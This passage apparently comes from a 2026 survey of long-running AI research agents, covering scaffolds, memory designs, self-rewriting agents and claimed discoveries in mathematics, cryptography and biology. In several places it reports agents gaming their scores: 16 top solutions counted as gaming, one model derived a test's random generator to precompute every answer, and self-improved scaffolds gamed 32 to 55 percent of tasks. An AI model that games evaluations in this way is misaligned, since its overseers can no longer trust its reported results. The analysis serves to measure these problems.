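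That describes Kimi well. Opus showed the opposite pattern. Its average stayed almost the same in OpenCode, while its best score rose by 0.035, the largest change in the comparison. Changes within categories were larger. GPT-5.5's best score on GPU code fell from 0.722 in Claude Code to 0.476 in OpenAI's Codex, but that category has only four tasks, so a single task dropping from nearly 1 to 0 would be enough to cause this.

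Xu and colleagues had seen a far larger effect. On 25 of the tasks, an earlier Kimi model averaged 0.21 in one scaffold and 0.64 in another. But they had rewritten the second scaffold's system prompt to tell the agent not to submit its first working solution and to keep optimizing. Li and colleagues gave agents the same task instructions in every scaffold, which may be why the scaffold made so little difference.

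A few targeted rules can still help. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the scaffold around LongCat over four rounds, using three software tasks. Claude added instructions to work out what the verifier rewards, to try a larger change when the score stalls, and to restore the best version before finishing. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on those three and by 0.06 on the other software tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on software tasks with the same rules, but there was no clear gain in the other categories.

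### Three new approaches among 252 solutions

A high score does not show whether an agent had a new idea. Li and colleagues took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories based on the code changes and the agent's journal. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Sixteen gamed the score, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. After a manual check of the candidates, only three counted as new approaches.

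GLM built a circuit that compares numbers without spare bits. Kimi predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture moves. LongCat found a handful of bits in an image recognition network that would disable the network if flipped. All three solutions used familiar components in an unexpected way, and none came from the two models whose best scores were highest.

The review covered only top-scoring solutions, so gaming was more likely to appear in it. In one example, Opus 4.7 worked out the random number generator behind a text-comparison test, computed all one million answers during the warm-up and received a full score of 1.0. The review would also have missed an original idea that needed more work to score well, because the same model's more conventional run would have outscored it.

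The judge is a bigger worry. Li and colleagues told it to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, and people checked only the solutions it flagged as new, so they could correct false alarms but not catch original solutions it had missed. Li and colleagues also gave the judge no worked example of a new approach, to avoid supplying a template. Yet the rubric's list of signs of novelty included treating a bit-flipping attack as a search for the weight whose loss makes the network collapse, which is very close to what LongCat did.

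Model judges of novelty can be unstable. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six models which of two research ideas was more original. When they removed a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Letting judges search the literature helped little. Judging ideas one at a time, the method Opus 4.8 used here, worked better for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, whose F1 score stayed between 74 and 93 percent as the prompt and the set of ideas varied.

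Other studies mostly find that such judges are too generous. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that experts agreed with each other 60 percent of the time on which research questions were less obvious, but agreed with model judges as little as 22 percent of the time. The models also favoured machine-written questions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) likewise reports that models rate AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. Newer judges may be better. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ratings of 72 ideas had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' ratings, about the same as the correlation between the experts' own ratings (0.57).

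The exact count of three is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that new approaches were rare does not depend on it. Even if the judge had missed nine out of every ten, there would have been only 30 among the 252. Checking a few dozen randomly chosen rejects would have shown roughly how many it missed.

The tasks also gave agents little reason to be original, since known techniques were enough for a high score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar pattern over twelve weeks of commercial use: agents thoroughly explored the limits of a design, and people then changed the design. In one system, more than 150 rounds showed that two goals conflicted under the existing model, and a person got around the conflict by adding a processing step. The paper claims that the agent could never have proposed this step, but a single case is not enough to show that.

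### Models released since July 2026

Li and colleagues finished their runs on July 10, 2026, and most of the models they tested now have successors. By the end of that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were on the leaderboard of *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 agent tasks. By November, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) had tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two versions of Gemini 4, Kimi K3.1, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

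Their 26 engineering tasks are different and harder, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, but typical runs still score well below the best ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6 percent over eight attempts per task, and its best attempts averaged 68.3. Astra averaged 44.2 percent, and its best attempts averaged 58.3. An agent that picked among its attempts using only its own tests would keep about half of the gain from average to best. Stopping early is now less of a problem for some models. Astra used 95 percent of its time on average, and Fable 5.2 used 86 percent.

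*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 to 24 hours to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. The scaffold prompted any agent that tried to finish early to keep going. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score still improved in the second half. Opus 5.5 built a method that compressed a video generator's working memory by a factor of about 20, with better picture quality than the published human method, which managed a factor of about 7. It used two textbook techniques, principal component analysis and entropy coding, so combining known methods can still produce a large advance.

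Those runs also show how hard it is to know when to give up. In 51 of them, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its budget without improvement. In 29 of the 51, the gain was more than 1 percent.

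## Memory, fresh starts and self-revision in long runs

A run of a day or more also produces far more text than a model can use at once. In the longest runs described below, agents processed a billion tokens, about a thousand times what fits in a large context window. The scaffold therefore has to determine which parts of the earlier work are available in the next model call.

### Four ways to carry work forward

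| Method | What the next call reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the history | Every earlier message and tool result | The cost grows with each step, and old dead ends stay in view |
| Compact it | A summary of the older part, plus recent steps | The summary may leave out a detail that matters later |
| Write notes | Whatever files the agent opens | The agent has to write the right things down and look them up again |
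| Start fresh from saved state | The current program, its scores and a short brief | Anything that nobody saved is gone |

The model rereads the history on every call, so over n steps that each add k tokens, it reads about k·n²/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens per step, a single session of 1,000 steps requires reading about 500 million tokens. Splitting the same steps into twenty separate sessions of 50 reduces this to about 25 million, or 30 million if every call also includes a 5,000-token description of the work so far.

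A long history can also hold an agent back. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in CORAL, a scaffold in which several agents each keep one long conversation. The task was to speed up a piece of GPU code. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their programs optimal, and in 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions they called no tools. CORAL restarted them, but each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

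Throwing old results away causes problems too. In another CORAL run, the agents were building a compiler for the programming language Lua. One agent added some missing number formats and wrote a note about it. A program from a different line of work later took the lead, and it lacked those formats for 33 attempts, until a second agent happened to reread old notes and added them, which set a new best score. Two more agents then separately made the same repair. The notes had preserved the finding, but nothing in the scaffold tracked which findings the leading program lacked or which agents were already adding them.

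### Ten weeks on one neural network

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, relied mainly on notes. At University College Dublin, they had a single agent work on designing an image recognition network for about ten weeks. It submitted about 150 training jobs and used 2,400 GPU-hours. Most vision transformers use attention to let each part of an image draw on information from other parts. This network could use attention only between channels, the different features it computes across the image. Few published recipes fit that constraint, so they expected some of the model's intuitions to be wrong.

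The agent had four research tools: version control for its code, a service that tracked every training run, a permanent research log and, from the second stage on, access to papers and code repositories. It ran one experiment at a time and changed one thing in each. It kept the change if the result beat the current best network and undid it otherwise.

Each log entry gave the reason for the experiment, the literature behind it, the exact change, the budget and the result. The agent had to read the log at the start of every session. When the log grew too long for the model to use well, the agent also began writing a short summary of its findings, which it updated periodically. Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the fixed format for entries to save tokens, and report that the agent's decisions got worse.

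On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, progress came quickly, stalled, and then partly recovered:

| Stage | Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick gains | 6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| Tuning | 7 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| Plateau | 29 | 6 | 0.17 points |
| Recovery | 21 | 8 | 0.19 points |

The first experiment added a small feedforward network to each attention block, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked. It raised accuracy from 69.7 to 91.1 percent, which was four-fifths of the total gain. On the plateau, five of the six kept changes gained 0.13 points or less, including one that gained 0.01, or one image in 10,000. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful experiment with other random seeds, so some of these gains may be noise.

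The recovery began when the researchers gave the agent access to the literature, let it change the code as well as the settings, and required it to cite a source for each idea or say the idea was its own. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 percent. Accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.6 percent, cutting errors by 30 percent. Because all three changes were made at once, we can't tell which helped most.

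The log did not prevent the agent from applying old conclusions where they no longer held. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on the harder CIFAR-100. The agent kept its CIFAR-10 settings when it moved to CIFAR-100, and retested them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labelling each finding with the dataset and model size it came from, and retesting the most important ones when either changes.

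They list nine interventions, from issuing the research brief to ending the project. In between, they fixed a fault in how the agent waited for jobs, gave it more tools, moved it to larger problems, pointed out a plateau and asked for bolder ideas. They also supplied five example directions, and the agent tried a version of each. During active periods, someone spent one to two hours a day watching for problems. The agent chose every individual experiment, but people recognised when a line of work had stopped producing progress, which is one of the four decisions an unsupervised agent would have to make.

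The agent had trouble with this decision even when it had written the right choice in its own notes. In the last stage, on the large ImageNet dataset, it found a small improvement and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its log that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but the next experiment was another variation. More generally, it always built on the current best network, stayed close to its latest success, returned to safe ideas after a bold one failed, and drew on the same familiar papers.

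Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this on the workflow. Their keep-or-undo rule, like the one in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, amounts to greedy hill climbing, and the agent cannot return to an earlier branch. They attribute only two problems mainly to the model, the retreat after failure and the reliance on familiar papers. They conclude that workflow design mattered at least as much as the agent's capability.

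The recovery suggests that the workflow mattered, because the agent's behaviour changed when its permitted actions did. The comparison with capability is weaker, because Safdar and Saadeldin never ran the same workflow with a better or worse model. When Li and colleagues varied both the model and the scaffold on their 36 tasks, the ranking of the models stayed the same in every scaffold, though none of those scaffolds imposed a hill-climbing rule. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that their result comes from one run of one agent on one problem.

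### Stateless Language Agents

One of their proposals is to develop several designs in parallel, so that a new approach has time to catch up with the leader. The Stateless Language Agents (SLA) scaffold does this, and it also ends every conversation after a single piece of work. It runs in cycles:

1. The scaffold writes a summary for an agent called the Advisor, with the task, the best program so far and recent results grouped by approach. It separates ideas that ran and did not help from programs that crashed, so that a bug does not count as evidence against an idea.
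2. The Advisor, in a new session, assigns an experiment to each of three Workers.
3. Each Worker, also in a new session, sees only the task, its assignment, its own saved program and the result of its last trial. It writes a new version.
4. An evaluator that the Workers cannot alter scores the new version. The scaffold saves the program and the score, and clears the Worker's session.
5. After three trials each, the Advisor reviews the assignments. A Worker that gets a new direction starts again from the best program overall.

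The scaffold keeps a Worker's improvement even if it scores below the overall best. It keeps programs, scores and error reports, but not the agents' reasoning.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested SLA on a public programming test from Anthropic, in which the goal is to write a program that runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. They ran SLA and three other scaffolds three times each with GPT-5.5 and a budget of a billion tokens per run. SLA averaged 1,112 cycles, and the next best, SwarmResearch, averaged 1,276. SLA reached that second average after 67.9 million tokens, 14.5 times fewer than the 986.3 million SwarmResearch used. The worst SLA run (1,122) beat the best of the nine other runs (1,191). At the listed prices, SLA's average token costs about 15 percent more because fresh sessions reuse less cached text, so the cost was closer to 12 or 13 times lower. With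 Claude Opus 4.8 and one run per scaffold, SLA needed 6.4 times fewer tokens than the strongest of the other scaffolds.

On four long projects from the FrontierSWE benchmark, SLA started behind and finished ahead:

| Task | SLA, 175M tokens | Best rival, 175M | SLA, 700M tokens | Best rival, 700M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libexpat to assembly | 18.8 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Git to Zig | 20.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
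| Dart to Haskell | 15.4 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| Lua compiler | 80.2 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 90.7 |

A test that stopped at a quarter of the budget would have ranked SLA below the strongest rival every time. But these are single runs, and the scores vary a lot. In a separate comparison, SLA scored 14.8 on the Dart task with one Worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with fifteen. There is no obvious reason for three and fifteen Workers to do so much better than seven on this task, so chance probably plays a large part. With one, seven or fifteen Workers, SLA would have lost to SwarmResearch on Dart. Its lead on libexpat held with all four Worker counts.

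Fresh starts alone do not explain the kernel result, because EvoX, one of the rivals, also launched a new agent for every attempt and averaged 1,343 cycles. What the new agent reads seems to matter more. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues let the Workers read the full record and each other's programs, a billion-token run ended at 1,336 cycles, and SLA's advantage disappeared. That was a single run, but shorter tests with three runs each showed an effect in the same direction. Progress also slowed without the Advisor's assignments, and Workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens.

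In Li and colleagues' test, fresh agents usually did worse, but they received only the program. SLA's Workers also get feedback and an experiment chosen from everyone's results. SLA can choose what to pass on because every result has a score. Zhang, Ji and colleagues did not test SLA on goals that are vague or slow to evaluate.

### Practice at a board game

Agents can easily save a program and its score, but skill is harder to write down. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham tested whether agents could write down skill at Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness adventure played mostly with cards. They chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it from training. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part 30 times. The models could take notes, and they knew that only the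 last fifth of the games counted.

The three models' scores did not improve, and all stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human player had achieved. The models also explored little. Players build a deck before each game, and each model used its favourite of the 32 basic deck types in at least half of its practice games. Missing knowledge was only part of the problem, because a strategy guide written by an experienced player raised scores by just 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

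The July result no longer describes the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it worked out how to exploit a single card. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes, but more capable models have since taken better notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation to record objects, rules and unfinished plans in another set of unfamiliar games.

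How much history an agent should keep also depends on the model. In the board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the scaffold compacted its history at 250,000 tokens than when it did so only once the context window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with early compaction. A memory design tuned for one model may therefore hinder its successor, which is one reason to let agents adjust their own scaffolds.

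### Scaffolds that agents rewrite

The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from a simple coding agent with two tools and runs an outer loop around it:

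```
archive = [starting agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = choose from archive     # favours high scores and few offspring
    parent reads its own test logs and proposes one new feature
    child = parent's code, with the feature added by the parent
    test child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well
    if child can still edit code:  add child to archive
```

The model's weights stay the same, and only the scaffold changes. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified in about two weeks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing exact strings, and a routine that made several attempts and had a model choose the best.

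The starting agent was deliberately basic, which explains part of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the SWE-bench run, had already scored 49 percent in a scaffold written by people. The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly rediscovered what human engineers knew, but without their help. Its improvements carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19 percent in the original scaffold and 59.5 percent in the evolved one.

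The archive avoids the hill climbing that trapped the Dublin agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. The system did worse when Zhang, Hu and colleagues let it build only on its latest version. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that better coding agents are better at revising themselves.

A good test score is still an indirect measure of that ability. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descent. People also wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed rule for choosing parents. Later systems such as Hyperagents can rewrite their own procedure for making changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

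AIDE², from the company Weco, applies the idea to research agents. In the setup described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent in the inner loop improves code on various AI research tasks. The outer loop rewrites that agent's scaffold and tests whether the new version makes better use of a fixed budget on those tasks. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that AIDE² found seven successive improvements over eight days without human intervention, including new search rules and a memory that compresses the context. The improvements also held on four benchmarks that the outer loop had not used.

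Both systems depend heavily on the score because the outer loop keeps any change that raises it, even by luck. Suppose 80 equally good agents each take a 60-task test, and each solves 40 percent of tasks on average. The standard error of each score is up to √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, so the best score could easily be 15 points too high. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by retesting the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks, and the gains with other models and benchmarks are further evidence that the improvement was real.

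More tasks do not help if agents can game them. An outer loop that rewards gaming will produce scaffolds that are better at gaming, and each generation can build on the last. With AIDE², however, the rate of gaming on a separate set of tasks fell from 55 to 32 percent, below the 39 percent of a scaffold engineered by people. That is encouraging, especially as the outer loop did not select for less gaming, but 32 percent is still far too high to accept the results unchecked.

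Even an honest score eventually stops being useful. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) notes that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Someone then has to provide a harder test, as Epoch AI did when it banned the card.

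## Discoveries with little human input in mathematics, cryptography and biology

In mathematics, agents can test their work with a proof checker, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It works for any theorem that can be stated precisely, so it will still work as agents improve. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), published on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

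The model solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it, so the full list must have had several thousand. By supplying the list, OpenAI made much of the choice of research question for the model, because mathematicians had decided long before that these problems mattered.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the most surprising results came three weeks later and concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. For example, a rule might require that switch 1 is on, switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The science journalist 许 (2026) points out in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and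 cryptography translate into this form.

Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 1,000 for 10 switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. A cleverer algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps is far faster, but the work still doubles with every two or three extra switches, because 1.3ⁿ is about 2^(0.38n).

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Proving it would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A single 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n would refute it.

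OpenAI's model found one. For n switches and m rules, its running time is

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The first part grows only moderately. In the exponent, n is multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c. It shrinks very slowly, though, even if one ignores the constant hidden in the O and uses logarithms to base 2:

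| Number of switches | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |

The real algorithm needs even larger puzzles before it helps. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the discovery doesn't speed up anything in practice.

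Its importance is theoretical. Many results had the form "if ETH is true, this other problem is hard". For example, ETH implies that no method of finding k people who all know each other in a network of n can do much better than checking every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. The conclusions of such results have now lost their support, although Fortnow notes that they may still be true.

许 describes the refutation as an important step towards solving P versus NP. Fortnow's account gives reason to doubt this, because the algorithm offers no improvement for many other hard problems. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through n cities. The best algorithms need about 2ⁿ steps, or 2²⁰ for 20 cities. A simple translation into 3-SAT uses one true/false variable for every pairing of a city with a position on the route, so 20 cities need at least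 400 variables. Even a 3-SAT algorithm that took only 2^(0.1 × 400) = 2⁴⁰ steps would be about a million times slower than the direct approach.

### Two companies, the same problems

OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26. Ten days earlier, an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation with 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That is about 300 times as much text as an agent wrote in an average run on ProgramBench, the program-building benchmark. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The preprint server Hexagon labels the paper as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

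"No human input" refers to the search for the algorithm. The statement does not specify who set the problem, but people had posed the question 27 years earlier.

A month later the two companies again solved the same problem, this time on the same day. It involves two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is easy to compute even for a large table, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations for a table with n rows. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

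*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic released a proof on November 23 that the permanent requires at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and OpenAI then released a proof of a weaker bound, exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial nᵏ = exp(k · log n), so both results prove the conjecture that the permanent can't be computed in polynomially many operations.

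This overlap suggests that both companies point their models at the best-known open problems. This makes sense, since a solution is certain to interest other mathematicians, but it means these successes provide little evidence about whether an agent could find a worthwhile question by itself.

### What a proof checker settles

Both companies had their 3-SAT results checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A very simple theorem in Lean looks like this:

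```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The claim comes before `:=` and the proof after it. Here the claim is that a + b = b + a for any two natural numbers, and the proof cites a fact from Lean's library. A small core program checks each proof, even one of a hundred thousand lines, down to the basic rules of logic and accepts it only if it proves exactly the stated claim.

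Of the four decisions a supervisor makes, a proof checker completely takes over the one about whether the result holds. It also rules out the kind of luck that probably raised the best score of Wen and colleagues' nine agents. If an agent tried 650 worthless ideas, a statistical test with the usual 5 percent threshold would pass about 32 of them, while a proof checker would pass none, even if the agent tried a million. OpenAI can therefore tolerate a failure rate above 90 percent and still rely on every proof that passes.

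Human referees can't offer this. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several landmark proofs, and writes that mathematicians sometimes have to trust the authors and hope that others have read the paper. Few people are qualified to referee long, specialised proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow expected AI systems to be able to put well-written proofs through Lean soon, leaving referees more time to judge whether a result deserves publication.

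Someone still has to check that the formal claim means what it should. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that an account balance never falls below zero, but defines the balance as a natural number. Natural numbers are never negative, so Lean will accept a proof even if the program lets customers overdraw. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's result and confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still refutes ETH. The reader has to examine only the claim and the definitions it uses. Lean can check the proof, which is usually far longer, and list any extra assumptions it relies on.

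Readers can also verify a proof without understanding why it works. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript, but had nothing to say when the advisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind it. OpenAI's mathematics puts a whole field in this position. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to make sense of the results.

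Ryan Williams of MIT was the shepherd for the 3-SAT result and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, they worked without pay and without signing a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the release. They plan a proof that people can read in full, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person one in 2027.

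Other researchers moved faster, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate nondeterministic machines, which are theoretical computers that can follow many possible paths at once. The computer's result was available from the start, but people needed an explanation they could follow before they could build on it.

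### After 650 failed ideas

When a proof fails, a proof checker such as Lean can show which step is wrong, but not whether the approach is hopeless or needs only one more good idea, so an agent can't rely on it to decide when to give up.

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Sumner left all the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked.

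Sumner asked for another attempt, and this time Claude directed some 60 subagents in Claude Code over a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and carried out thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function. This work produced a new lower bound but not a proof of the hypothesis. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens.

The scaffold let the model divide up the work and test ideas with little effort before trying to prove them. Sumner contributed no mathematics, but without the second prompt the project would have ended with 650 failures. A scaffold could easily send such a prompt automatically, as the one in *Agentic-imodels* does with the word "Continue". It is harder to know which failed projects deserve one. With more than 3,000 unsolved problems left on a list like OpenAI's, running 60 subagents for another day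 and a half on each would be expensive.

Persistence evidently worked on this problem. Aaronson writes that by late November Anthropic had released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis as a special case.

### The attack on HAWK

Attacks in cryptography can be checked almost as reliably, at least when an attacker can carry them out. A digital signature scheme gives each user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone verify the signature. Anyone can test a forgery by running the scheme's verification program, which immediately accepts or rejects it.

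HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. Nobody had deployed it yet, but it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. That is nearly $1,700 an hour, compared with $22 per agent-hour for Wen and colleagues' agents, so the model probably did much of the work in parallel.

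Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The division of labour differed from that in the 3-SAT case. The search for a standard had already raised the question of whether anyone could break HAWK with less effort than its designers had estimated. The model found the attack, but a person worked alongside it, so the result doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

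Verification was also less automatic. Because an attack of 2⁶⁴ steps is still a huge computation, experts usually have to check the reasoning behind its estimated cost and try the method on smaller keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). This was the most convincing confirmation, because the designers knew the scheme best and had good reason to defend it.

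### A CRISPR-like system with no known function

Many bacteria protect themselves from viruses with CRISPR systems, which store short pieces of viral DNA. When the virus returns, enzymes use copies of those pieces to recognise its DNA and cut it. Biologists turned one of these systems into a widely used tool for editing genes, so a new, similar system could be valuable.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works full-time in ten years.

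The announcement led to a dispute over who had found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

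Anthropic's statement, if correct, rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. It doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion, because people could have steered the search without seeing that work. The two groups may also have made the same discovery independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with 3-SAT. Publishing the agents' instructions and full logs would show how much guidance the agents received. A proof checker wouldn't help answer this question even in mathematics, since Lean accepts a valid proof no matter who thought of it.

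As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Software can verify part of such a finding by confirming that the DNA sequences are in the database and calculating how likely a resemblance is to be accidental. If a match this close arises by chance once in a billion comparisons, a search through 100 million sequences would produce 0.1 accidental matches on average, so the resemblance is probably not accidental. But related enzymes can do quite different jobs, and no calculation on the sequences can establish for certain which job this one does.

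To find out what a new system does, biologists have to make its enzymes, put them into living cells and observe what happens. This can take weeks, and the result depends on the conditions they choose. Unlike a mathematical proof, which covers every case of its theorem, an experiment covers only the cases someone tried. If bacteria with the new system survive a virus that kills other bacteria, the system probably helps defend them. If they die, the system may have some other function, or the biologists may have picked the wrong virus.

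## Two unpublished papers given to agents: the shadow evaluations

Most questions in machine learning research have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a person has to judge the answer. The best judges are people who have already spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues built a test on this idea in August 2026. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper. The agent had to research the question and write its own paper, which the original authors then graded as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it.

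Scored benchmarks cannot test this kind of work, because an agent with a score to improve doesn't need to choose among hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed. In a shadow evaluation, people still choose the research question, but the agent has to make the other three decisions a supervisor usually makes: which method to use, whether the result holds, and when to stop or start over.

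The method also avoids a main weakness of blind peer review, since the graders know the question in detail. The agent cannot look up the original findings or remember them from training, because they are not online. The test resembles the way a laboratory might use such agents, with a researcher handing over a question and judging whether the answer helps. But it needs experts willing to give days of their time, and Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers.

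### Personas and distribution shift

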